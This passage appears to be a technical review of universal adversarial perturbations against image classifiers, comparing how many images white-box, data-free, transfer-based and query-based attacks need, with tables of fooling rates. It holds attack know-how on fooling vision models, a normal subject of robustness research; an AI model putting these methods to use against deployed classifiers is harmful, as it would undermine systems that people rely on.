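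Weng and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations depend on the classifier and are "agnostic to the input data". Their test supports a narrower claim, because it covers only one classifier, one untargeted loss and one target label, with pictures all drawn from ImageNet's training set and no set smaller than 100. They also don't say whether they kept to five passes. Five passes make 5,000 updates with 20,000 pictures but only 25 with 100. Twenty-five updates seem too few to train a generator from scratch, so they may have trained longer on the small sets.

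Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked the same network with the same budget but got a very different result with the standard method, a perturbation optimised directly with a cross-entropy loss. They trained it for 20 passes in batches of 100. When every image came from a different class, the fooling rate rose only from 19.9% with one image to 22.0% with ten and 23.2% with 100, then reached 80.3% with 1,000.

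With everything else unchanged, they then adjusted a small square tile and repeated it across the picture, instead of adjusting every pixel of a 224 by 224 perturbation. With eight tiles in each direction, a tile is 28 by 28 pixels, so the attacker adjusts 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528. The idea came from a perturbation that ResNet-50 classified as coral, which had a clear coral texture in its corners but not in its centre. Copying a piece of the texture over the centre raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 84.3%.

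With the repeated tile, ten pictures were enough to change 71.7% of labels. One set of 100 gave 80.0%, and another, with ten pictures from each of ten classes, gave 87.8%. A set of 1,000 gave 92.7%.

The ten-picture result is sensitive to the number of tiles and the choice of pictures. Success fell to 41.8% with four tiles in each direction and to 37.6% with sixteen, and the method worked this well only when the pictures came from different classes. Huang and colleagues recommend eight tiles based on experiments with 1,000 pictures, so they didn't choose the setting to suit this result. But those experiments measured success on the validation set, and an attacker with ten pictures could not repeat them.

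### The measurements in one table

Budgets in the table are L-infinity limits on a scale from 0 to 255 unless marked otherwise. All results except Radji's are for ImageNet classifiers and validation images.

| Attack | Classifier | Budget | Measure | Success by number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | 10 | fooling rate | 500: over 30%; 2,000: about 50%; 10,000: 78.9% |
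| Iterative (Radji) | VGG-11, 20 classes | 2,000 in L2 | fooling rate | 1,000: about 40% |
| Iterative (Shafahi and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | 10 | error rate | 5,000: 59.3% |
| Gradient steps, capped loss (Shafahi and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | 10 | error rate | 5,000: 80.2% |
| Noise-fed generator (Mopuri and colleagues) | ResNet-152 | 10 | fooling rate | 1,000: 61.5%; 4,000: 78.2%; 10,000: 87.2%; 50,000: 91.2% |
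| Noise-fed generator (Zhang and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | about 10 | fooling rate | 4,000: about 80%; 10,000: 90.6% |
| The same with warping (Zhang and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | about 8, plus warping | fooling rate | 500: over 60%; 1,000: about 80%; 10,000: 94.4% |
| Disturbing one layer (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | VGG-19 | 10 | fooling rate | 16: 56%; 64: 60% |
| Direct (Weng and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 10 | fooling rate | 100: little lower than at 20,000; 20,000: 91.8% |
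| Image-fed generator (Weng and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 10 | fooling rate | 100: little lower than at 20,000; 20,000: 98.0% |
| Direct (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 10 | fooling rate | 1: 19.9%; 10: 22.0%; 100: 23.2%; 1,000: 80.3% |
| Direct, repeated tile (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 10 | fooling rate | 1: 23.8%; 10: 71.7%; 100: 80.0%; 1,000: 92.7% |

Several of these rows can't be compared directly. The error rates include the 30.3% of clean pictures that GoogLeNet gets wrong. The warped pictures exceed the limit used for the other attacks, and Radji used a different norm and far fewer classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the 78.9% for L-infinity but don't say which norm they used for their smaller sets. The ResNet-50 rows come closest to a fair comparison because they use the same classifier, budget and measure.

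### Why the results differ

With 64 to 100 pictures, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 was about 23% to 26% for the standard method as Huang and colleagues ran it, 44% for the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets, and 80% to 88% for the repeated tile. Weng and colleagues imply a rate near 90% or above. A tiled perturbation is an ordinary perturbation within the same budget, so the standard method could in principle have found it. A hundred pictures are evidently enough to find a strong perturbation for this network, even though the standard method failed to find one.

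Too few updates may be part of the reason. With a batch size of 100, 20 passes give 20 updates for either ten or 100 images, but 200 updates for 1,000 images. If Huang and colleagues used these settings at every size, the standard method's success followed the number of updates more closely than the number of images. Success rose by about one point between ten and 100 images, where the number of updates stayed the same, and by 57 points between 100 and 1,000 images, where it grew tenfold. Hayes and Danezis's experiment on CIFAR-10 has the same weakness.

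But if Weng and colleagues kept to five passes, they made only 25 updates with 100 images, hardly more than Huang and colleagues. The difference may then come from how quickly the perturbation grows. Weng and colleagues rescale theirs so that it uses the full budget after the first step, while Huang and colleagues start from zero and only trim values that exceed the budget, so their perturbation could still be well below the limit after 20 small steps. They don't give their step size, so this is a guess. Running both versions with the same number of updates would test it.

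The tile worked with the same 20 updates, perhaps because each of its pixels appears in 64 places and has a gradient that is the sum of the gradients at all of them. Shared effects add up in that sum, while details specific to one spot in one picture tend to cancel. That could make the search faster and less prone to overfitting. Success on the training pictures would help to tell these two benefits apart, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

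Their other results also look like a search that sometimes starts making rapid progress and sometimes doesn't. With two tiles in each direction, three different sets of 100 pictures gave fooling rates of 26%, 28% and 71%.

The number of training updates can't fully explain why larger image sets helped. Shafahi and colleagues gave their small sets extra passes and still saw a sharp improvement above 1,000 images. Mopuri and colleagues trained until success on held-out images stopped rising, and larger sets still helped, even beyond 10,000 images. Attacking Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 may take more images than attacking ResNet-50. Mopuri and colleagues' generator also had a harder task, because it had to produce a range of working perturbations. Each group varied the number of images on only one classifier, so the effect of the network is hard to separate from the effect of the method.

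The choice of loss matters about as much as a large change in the amount of data. At 20,000 images, Weng and colleagues found a spread of 16 points between losses in the direct set-up and 22 points with the generator. Mopuri and colleagues had to increase the number of images tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, to gain 26 points. A steep rise with one loss or a flat line with another is therefore weak evidence of how many images an attack needs in general.

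### Generators that take the picture as input

Most of these measurements concern universal perturbations. The exception is the generator of Weng and colleagues, which varies the perturbation from one image to the next. They found that its success fell little when it was trained on 100 images, though only for ResNet-50. One might expect such a generator to need more images than a universal perturbation does, because it has to learn how to vary the perturbation, and a large network could memorise a separate answer for each of 100 training images.

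The generator might have managed this by giving nearly the same output for every picture, in which case the result would again be about a universal perturbation. Weng and colleagues looked at examples from their generators and saw different patterns in flat and textured areas, so the output did depend on the picture. They don't say whether the generators trained on 100 pictures also did this.

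## Why a few images, or none, can be enough

Khrulkov and Oseledets used only 16 images to compute a perturbation that changed more than half of VGG-19's predicted labels. Sixteen images cannot show what ImageNet's 1,000 classes look like, so most of the information in the perturbation must have come from VGG-19's parameters, which were trained on about 1.28 million labelled images.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, backpropagating the loss through the frozen classifier gives the attacker 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, all of which depend on the classifier's weights. The picture only sets the point at which the attacker measures the classifier's sensitivity. Someone training a new classifier on the same picture would learn much less from it, because its label is one of 1,000 classes and so carries about ten bits.

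The attacker's task is also smaller than the classifier's. A classifier has to separate 1,000 classes in pictures it wasn't trained on, while the attacker only has to find a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern the size of a picture. A noise-fed generator may have millions of weights, but it is still trained to produce one good pattern or a family of them. If the same pattern raises the classifier's loss on most pictures, the attacker can find it from a small sample.

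### How averaging brings out a shared direction

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose each picture's gradient, scaled to length 1, has two parts. One part points along a direction s that is the same for every picture. The other is random noise, perpendicular to s and independent from one picture to the next. Let the cosine of the angle between each gradient and s be c = 0.1. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.1 is far above chance. Even so, noise makes up 99% of each gradient's squared length.

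Now average the gradients of n pictures. The shared part keeps its length c, but the noise partly cancels, and its squared length falls from 1 − c² to (1 − c²)/n. The cosine between the average and s is therefore

√(nc² / (nc² + 1 − c²))

| Pictures averaged | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

A single image gives almost no information about s. A hundred images give a usable estimate, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds very little. The size of the classifier's training set doesn't appear in the formula, so "0.1% of the training set" is a poor way to describe how much data an attacker needs.

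Reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes about 1/c² images, which is about 10 if c is 0.3, 100 if it is 0.1 and 400 if it is 0.05. Modest differences between classifiers or losses could therefore change the number of images considerably, which may be one reason the measured curves disagree so much.

Real gradients are more complicated. Gradients from pictures of the same class probably share other components besides s, which averaging doesn't cancel. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that their smallest sets worked well only when the pictures came from different classes. The gradients also change as the perturbation grows, so the attacker has to average again at every step. Finally, a high cosine with s doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate, because the perturbation could still be too small to change many labels.

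### Directions that many pictures share

The example assumes that the shared direction exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that something like it does when they found the first universal perturbations, because a single change could hardly work on most pictures unless the classifier's decision boundaries had a similar shape around all of them. A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the classifier scores two classes equally. For a picture x, let r(x) be the shortest perturbation that moves x to the boundary. Because r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, it gives the boundary's orientation near x.

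Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea into two theorems. One assumes that the boundary near each picture is flat, and that the perturbations r(x) all have length 1 and lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Under these assumptions, there is a single perturbation, no longer than √(em)/p (where e ≈ 2.72), that changes the label of at least a share 1 − p of pictures when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. This bound grows with √m, whereas the length random noise needs grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

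The boundaries of a linear classifier with ten classes face in at most nine independent directions, so √m is at most 3, while √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. The theorem also suggests why a few images could be enough, since nine suitable ones would determine the whole subspace no matter how many images the classifier was trained on.

For deep networks, though, the r(x) spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model allows only universal perturbations that are longer than real ones. The other theorem therefore takes curvature into account. A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends round a picture, a perturbation can cross it without heading towards the nearest point. If the boundary bends this way around most pictures along the same m directions, with curvature of at least κ, a universal perturbation exists with a length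 of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, so an attacker needs a smaller change when the shared curvature is stronger.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how the decision boundary of LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, curves near different images. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes the boundary's curvature. They then averaged the 100 matrices and kept the few directions with the greatest average curvature. Near 1,000 validation images not used in the calculation, the boundary curved the same way along these directions, while it was almost flat along random ones.

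Perturbations drawn at random from the curved subspace, without further optimisation, changed the network's label for nearly 85% of validation pictures. They were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most pictures. The original iterative method needed at least 2,000 pictures to do about as well. Random draws from a subspace built from the r(x), which ignores curvature, did worse.

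This is the most direct evidence that a small sample can reveal a shared weakness. It comes from the same dataset on which Hayes and Danezis's generator reached only 17.1% with 50 images, though the comparison is loose because the two attacks used different networks and budgets. Still, 100 images contained enough information for a strong attack on LeNet when the attacker used second derivatives to extract it.

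Khrulkov and Oseledets found shared directions in a different quantity, the first derivatives of one layer near the network's input. Their perturbation is the leading singular vector of the whole batch's derivatives. It seems to depend little on the images, since neither using a larger batch nor swapping in new images between steps of the calculation changed the fooling rate much.

Khrulkov and Oseledets reached about 63% on VGG-19 after adjusting how they measured the layer's disturbance. The iterative method reached roughly 20% with 128 images, and they estimated it would have needed about 3,000 to reach 60%.

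Their perturbations look like dense patterns of edges and closely resemble published images of what activates an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Layers nearer the input also gave better perturbations. Almost every photograph contains edges, so any 16 photographs would activate mostly the same detectors, which would explain why such a small batch was enough.

### The perturbation as a feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary. They argue that a universal perturbation contains a strong feature of some class, so the classifier responds to the perturbation as the signal and to the picture as noise, the reverse of how people usually think of them.

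Their evidence comes from logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. They fed the classifier the picture alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, which gave three lists of 1,000 logits, and measured how closely the list for the sum correlated with each of the others. As a check, they added ordinary photographs together in pairs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases the matching photograph was the one whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's.

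For a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the logits of the perturbed picture correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the clean picture. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the clean picture did, though the difference was less clear. By contrast, the logits of a perturbation computed for one particular picture correlated only weakly with those of the perturbed picture, even though the attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its picture.

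If images are only background noise, their content should hardly matter. This fits the team's success with photographs from outside the target model's training data. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble a photograph.

The 2019 paper *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that perturbations made for individual pictures with a single gradient step do line up with a universal direction, and that most of them lie in a small common subspace. Zhang and colleagues used an attack with many steps, which may explain why their result differs. A single step may mostly follow what the pictures' gradients have in common, while repeated steps find weaknesses peculiar to one picture.

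### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The geometric account and the feature account may describe the same thing. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, examined how moving an image along each of the curved directions changed the class scores. Most directions were associated with a particular class. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, moving almost any image along one of them changed its label to "frog". The network classified a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes as a frog, although the stripes look nothing like a frog.

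Jetley and colleagues also found that the score for a class is approximately the sum of two terms, one that depends only on how far the picture lies along the direction and one that depends on everything else in the picture. If the score were exactly this sum, a step along the direction would change it by the same amount for any two pictures that started equally far along, and an attacker could measure that change from a handful of pictures.

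On LeNet, the curved subspace gave better perturbations than the subspace of the r(x). This favours the geometric account, which predicts the difference, over the feature account, which doesn't address it. Zhang and colleagues found strong perturbations by ordinary gradient steps, without measuring curvature. This is only weak evidence against the geometric account, because the original iterative method doesn't measure curvature either, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations still point along highly curved directions.

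The correlations between logits are also weaker evidence than they look. If a perturbation makes a classifier label nearly every picture "sea lion", the logits of the perturbed pictures must have much in common, whatever the reason. The perturbation produces similar logits on its own, with no picture underneath, which is more informative.

A better test of the geometric and feature accounts would be to subtract the perturbation instead of adding it. If the perturbation works because the decision boundary bends around the images, subtracting it should work about as well as adding it, because the boundary is there on both sides. If it works because it contains sea-lion-like shapes, there is no obvious reason for its negative to be classified as a sea lion too. Jetley and colleagues found that class scores were often roughly symmetrical, with steps in either direction leading to the same class,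 which supports the geometric account for the networks they studied. Zhang and colleagues' targeted perturbations for ImageNet show faint sea-lion-like patterns, so the feature account may fit those better.

An attacker needs about the same number of images under either account. In both, whatever makes a perturbation work on most images is a property of the classifier, and the attacker uses the images to find it.

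### Attacks without any pictures

An attacker with the classifier's parameters can also do without pictures altogether. Fast Feature Fool is the 2017 data-free attack that did better on CIFAR-10 than the 50-picture generator. It feeds the perturbation into the classifier on its own and tries to make every layer respond as strongly as possible. In the form that Weng and colleagues give, the loss is

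L = −log(a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K)

where a₁ to a_K are the average activations of the K convolutional layers. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activation of a weakly responding layer lowers the loss as much as doubling that of a strongly responding one. The idea is that a pattern which over-excites the layers by itself will also swamp whatever they would compute from a picture. No label or picture appears in the loss, so training never aims directly at a wrong answer, and on deep networks the results are modest.

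Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, replaced the missing training images with synthetic ones extracted from the classifier. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class, stopping once the classifier's confidence reached a level picked at random between 55% and 99%. Varying the level gave them both easy and difficult examples. They also rotated, cropped and recoloured the images slightly as they went, so that the result would not depend on exact pixel positions.

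The result, which they call a class impression, looks like a jumble of textures and parts from the class. They made ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used all 10,000 to train a generator that takes noise as input, much as they would have used photographs. The method needs no outside list of classes because the classifier has one output for each.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, get their training images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a half-trained perturbation contains more than one class. The classifier DenseNet-121 labelled one perturbation "safe" as a whole, but labelled pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". At each step they add random noise to the current perturbation, cut out ten regions, enlarge them to full size and use them as images to attack. They rotate, rescale or shuffle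 these images, and give more weight to those on which the perturbation has had little effect. The loss still rewards strong activations, as in Fast Feature Fool.

The fooling rates in this table are for white-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 10. Lee and colleagues use the method in the last row for comparison. It dates from 2023 and combines gradients from many small batches of real images.

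| Attack | Real pictures | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool (2017) | none | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% |
| Class impressions (2018) | none | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Pseudo-semantic prior (2025) | none | 81.4% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% |
| Iterative (2016) | 10,000 | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
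| Gradient aggregation (2023) | ImageNet pictures | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |

The best attack that uses no images now does better on all four classifiers than the original method did with 10,000 images. It trails the stronger attack that uses images by two to three points on the VGG networks, eight on ResNet-152 and eleven on GoogLeNet. Much of what early researchers gained from real images was evidently available in the classifier's weights, but they lacked a good way to extract it.

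The 2025 method is not quite "without pictures", because Lee and colleagues chose several of its settings by testing on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's training set. One of these settings was the share of layers counted in the loss, which ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the classifier. An attacker with no pictures could not have chosen the settings this way. At least one of them mattered little, since using the same value for every classifier in the table made the result less than a point worse.

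Data-free attacks also help show what images contribute when an attacker has them. Lee and colleagues got better results with pieces of the perturbation than with random noise, and rotating or rescaling pure noise made attacks worse. Zhang and colleagues also had difficulty with white images and noise. A likely reason is that many units in these networks output zero, and pass no gradient back, unless their input is positive. A blank image fails to activate many units that a photograph would, so the gradient contains no information about them. A photograph, or a synthetic image with enough texture, activates the network roughly as its normal inputs do, and a few such images may activate most of the units that matter.

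### Where a shared pattern is missing or not enough

All of this depends on the classifier having a strong shared weakness, and not every classifier does. In adversarial training, developers perturb individual pictures and teach the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that in networks trained this way, the perturbations for different pictures no longer share a direction. In the averaging example, c would then be close to zero, and collecting more pictures would help little.

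Weng and colleagues found that universal perturbations made against an ordinary ResNet-50 changed at most 13.8% of labels on the most resistant adversarially trained version of the network. Perturbations computed on that version's own weights might do better.

Training on universal perturbations alone seems to protect much less. When Mopuri and colleagues retrained a classifier on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by their generator, the generator's success rate fell from 75.3% to 62.5%. They then trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and it reached 68.7%. The geometric account would predict this, because the curved subspace contains many very different perturbations, and a defence against some of them doesn't stop the rest.

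An attack's success also depends on the target network's architecture. Lee and colleagues' attack changed 86.6% of labels on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, but only 9.5% on DeiT3, a vision transformer, even with full access to it. That is about the rate for random noise on the networks in the table. They suggest that the method suits convolutional networks because they designed it for them, so the result doesn't rule out shared directions in transformers. However, high data-free rates have so far been shown only on convolutional networks.

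Targeted attacks are harder to achieve with a shared pattern. Over-exciting a network's layers doesn't let the attacker choose the wrong label, so the loss has to include the chosen class, and the pattern has to outweigh the content of many different pictures to produce that class. With 20,000 pictures and the same type of loss, Weng and colleagues' directly optimised perturbations changed 87.3% of ResNet-50's labels in untargeted attacks, but produced the chosen label on only 77.0% of pictures, averaged over eight labels. Some labels are much harder to produce than others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the success rate varied across eight target labels with a standard deviation of 17 points.

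Whether targeted attacks also need many more pictures is less clear, because Weng and colleagues' "grey owl" test covers only one label.

The averaging argument does not apply to perturbations that differ from picture to picture. An attacker who optimises each perturbation separately needs only the picture under attack, but also needs the classifier's gradients for that picture. A generator that takes the picture as input can learn the shared pattern from a small training set, but may need more data to learn the part that varies between pictures, which averaging removes.

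Even attacks that use no images need gradients from a trained classifier. An attacker who can only submit an image and see its label gets no gradients, so each image provides far less information than the 150,528 values in a gradient for a 224 × 224 color image.

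## Few images against a classifier the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without the target's parameters can train a perturbation against a downloaded substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. If the target accepts queries, the attacker can instead learn from its outputs.

### Two ways to overfit

When the attacker has white-box access to the target, a perturbation can overfit only to the attacker's images. If the attacker trains it on a substitute classifier instead, it can also overfit to the substitute by exploiting weaknesses that the target doesn't have. More images help with overfitting to the images, but they help less with overfitting to the substitute, because the attacker runs them all through the same substitute and learns nothing about how the target differs from it.

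Overfitting to the substitute occurs even in attacks on a single image. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an attack that changes every pixel once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the substitute's loss. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, this attack caused error rates of 49.2% on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on VGG-16. Splitting the change into ten smaller steps, with a new gradient each time, raised the error rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%.

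*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) combines the two problems in one inequality. With high probability, a targeted attack's error on the unseen classifier is at most the sum of its error on the substitute, the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in the family considered, and a minor term. Most attacks try to reduce only the first term. The second term depends on the worst pair in the family, so the bound may be far too pessimistic for a particular target.

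*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces both kinds of overfitting to sharp peaks in the loss. A perturbation at a sharp peak works well for the images and classifier used in training, but a small change in either makes it much weaker. Training on small batches helps avoid such peaks because the gradients are noisy. However, the noise can also cause errors, because many attacks keep only the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry is 0.70 for one batch and −0.01 for the next, the signs cancel, although the sum is clearly positive. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the gradients from many small batches and then take the sign of the sum.

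Generators face the same risk. *AIM* (2025) warns that one trained on a particular dataset or substitute may overfit to it.

### Transfer between three CIFAR-10 classifiers

Hayes and Danezis tested whether their generators' perturbations work on classifiers other than the one used in training. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget:

| Generator trained against | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 |
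|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| all three | 49.9% | 74.2% | 84.9% |

They point out that the VGG-19 generator loses only 5.4 points when it moves to ResNet-101, but this understates the loss from transfer because ResNet-101 is much easier to fool. An attacker who can read ResNet-101's parameters gets 85.1%, which is 23.9 points more than one who has to work through VGG-19. The average gap over the six pairs of different networks is about 16 points.

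Adding substitutes can hurt performance. In the last row, the generator trained against all three networks did worse on VGG-19 than either generator trained without it. That row doesn't test transfer, because every target was used in training.

The table covers only generators trained on the full 50,000 training images, so it doesn't directly show how well generators trained on small datasets transfer. The 50-image generator raised ResNet-101's error rate by about 11 points. If its effect transferred in the same proportions as the full-data generator's, it would add about nine points on DenseNet and six on VGG-19. This is only a guess, because a weak perturbation may not transfer in the same proportions as a strong one.

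### Dynamic maximin optimisation

The closest available test of small data and transfer together is by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. Their method tries to reduce both kinds of overfitting by varying the images and the substitute during training. It looks for the universal perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximises

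(1/n) Σ L(f_θᵢ*(xᵢ* + δ), yᵢ)

where the altered parameters θᵢ* and the altered image xᵢ* together minimise

L(f_θ′(x′), yᵢ), with ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂ ≤ r

Here θ denotes the substitute's original parameters, xᵢ is one of the n training images, yᵢ is the label the substitute gives it, and L is the cross-entropy. The inner minimisation raises the classifier's confidence in its original label as far as the limits ρ and r allow. The outer maximisation searches for a perturbation that still changes the label. A perturbation that only flips images already close to a decision boundary would do badly on this objective.

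Solving the problem exactly for every image would require storing a separate classifier for each one. Zhang and colleagues approximate it one batch at a time:

1. They copy the substitute and adjust the copy's parameters in ten steps to lower its loss on the clean images.
2. They adjust the images in ten steps to lower the copy's loss further.
3. They add δ to the adjusted images, compute how the copy's loss depends on δ, change δ to raise the loss and trim it to the budget.
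4. They discard the copy and the adjusted images, and start the next batch from the originals.

The limits ρ and r grow steadily over 20 passes through the data, so the task starts easy and gets harder. The order of the first two steps matters because a classifier adapted to altered images may become worse on real ones. Alternating between image steps and parameter steps did consistently worse than leaving out the inner minimisation.

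Each of five ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) served in turn as the substitute, and the perturbation was tested on the other four. Training used either 10,000 images, ten per class, or 500 random ones, with an L-infinity budget of 10. One baseline, the 2022 method AT-UAP, alters the images during training but not the substitute.

The averages that Zhang and colleagues publish include success on the substitute itself. This table separates the two, giving mean fooling rates over the five substitutes and over the 20 pairs of different networks:

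| Method | Substitute, 10,000 images | Substitute, 500 images | Other networks, 10,000 images | Other networks, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 69.4% | 27.1% | 39.8% | 19.8% |
| Generator (Poursaeed and colleagues) | 81.9% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 36.3% |
| Gradient steps (Shafahi and colleagues) | 91.7% | 60.4% | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 86.6% | 57.7% | 48.7% |
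| Gradient aggregation (Liu and colleagues) | 94.5% | 77.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| Dynamic maximin (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.9% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 59.4% |

With 500 images, dynamic maximin changed 59.4% of labels on networks it had not trained against. Four of the five older methods did worse with 10,000. Cutting the images from 10,000 to 500 lowered dynamic maximin's success rate on those networks by about five points, while moving from the substitute to another network lowered it by more than 30. For an attacker using this method, a substitute that resembles the target helps much more than additional images.

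The older methods depend more on data. With 500 images instead of 10,000, the success rate on other networks fell from 52.3% to 36.3% for the only generator in the comparison, and from 56.1% to 32.2% for ordinary gradient steps. Most of this loss had little to do with transfer, because both methods also became much weaker on the substitute. The generator's success on other networks was 64% of its success on the substitute with either number of images. This ratio fell only from 67% to 64% for dynamic maximin, but from 61% to 53% for gradient steps. A shortage of images therefore seems mainly to weaken the perturbation, without making it much more specific to the substitute.

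Varying the parameters seems to help transfer in particular. With 500 images, dynamic maximin was 5.7 points ahead of AT-UAP on the substitute and 10.7 points ahead on other networks. The reason isn't obvious, since a slightly altered VGG-16 is still not much like a ResNet. The variation may steer training away from the sharp peaks that Liu and colleagues describe.

As in several white-box experiments with small datasets, the 500-image results may reflect too few updates as well as too few images. Twenty passes in batches of 125 make 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but 80 with 500. If Zhang and colleagues kept these settings, some methods may have stopped before learning all they could from the 500 images. Gradient steps against ResNet-152 changed 18.9% of that network's own labels with 500 images, compared with 90.3% with 10,000. Dynamic maximin may also have had an advantage in a short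 run because it starts from random values spread across the whole budget, whereas gradient aggregation starts from zero.

The runs with ResNet-152 as the substitute also account for more than two-fifths of the headline result, a 12.1-point lead over gradient aggregation with 500 images. With 10,000 images, the lead is about three points.

Results vary widely around these averages, depending on the pair of networks. With 500 images, a dynamic maximin perturbation trained on VGG-19 changed 91.3% of labels on VGG-16, but one trained on AlexNet changed only 33.9% on ResNet-152. Transfer between the same two networks can also differ by direction. It reached 78.1% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 but 43.6% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't tell in advance which of these rates to expect.

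Using two substitutes together helped little with so few images. Compared with VGG-16 alone, AlexNet and VGG-16 together raised the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 50.0% to 56.2%, but lowered it on VGG-19 from 89.0% to 82.7% and on ResNet-152 from 43.6% to 42.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of images with VGG-19 as the substitute. Success rose with more images and then levelled off, though they show this only in a graph. Every network in the main comparison was trained on the same ImageNet training set and uses the same 1,000 labels, and the attacker's images also come from that set. Most studies of transfer likewise let the attacker know the target's training dataset and list of labels, according to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025).

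### When the attacker sees only the top label

An attacker without a substitute may be able to learn from the target's answers. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds a universal perturbation for a classifier that returns only its most probable label. At each step, the attacker picks a diagonal stripe, one pixel wide, in one colour channel. The attacker makes two versions of the current perturbation, one with the stripe added and one with it subtracted, and scales both to the allowed size. The attacker then applies each version to all the training images, sends them to the target, and keeps the version that changes more labels. A momentum term carries over part of the earlier changes so that successive steps don't cancel out.

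Wu and colleagues used 32 ImageNet images, each from a different class, to create a perturbation that fooled VGG-16 on more than 50% of 10,000 other images. The same perturbation fooled ResNet-50, which they had not queried, on more than 30%. Using 500 images raised these rates to 77.4% and 43.1%. Their formula for the fooling rate counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand.

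The queries replace the substitute and its gradients. They provide less information than gradients, since each step yields only a choice between two directions, so the attack needs many of them. Querying two versions of each of 32 images over 1,000 steps takes about 64,000 queries, and 500 images would take about a million. Wu and colleagues don't report a total, so these figures are calculated from their description of the procedure. Some attackers might find the images easier to obtain than the queries.

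A thousand such choices are enough only because the search is restricted to 672 numbers, one for each of 224 possible stripes in each of three colour channels. Huang and colleagues' repeated tile, which worked with ten images, restricts the search in much the same way. Wu and colleagues chose stripes because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them. Stripes with momentum fooled a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure on 83.1% of images, compared with 44.9% for random changes.

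The stripes may matter more than the information gained by querying the particular target. Wu and colleagues made a perturbation for each of five networks by querying it, using 500 images, and tested every perturbation on all five. For four of the targets, a perturbation made by querying another network worked better than the target's own. For instance, ResNet-50 changed its label on 40.9% of images with its own perturbation and on 43.1% with the one made for VGG-16. Wu and colleagues don't report testing striped patterns made without any queries, which would be a useful check.

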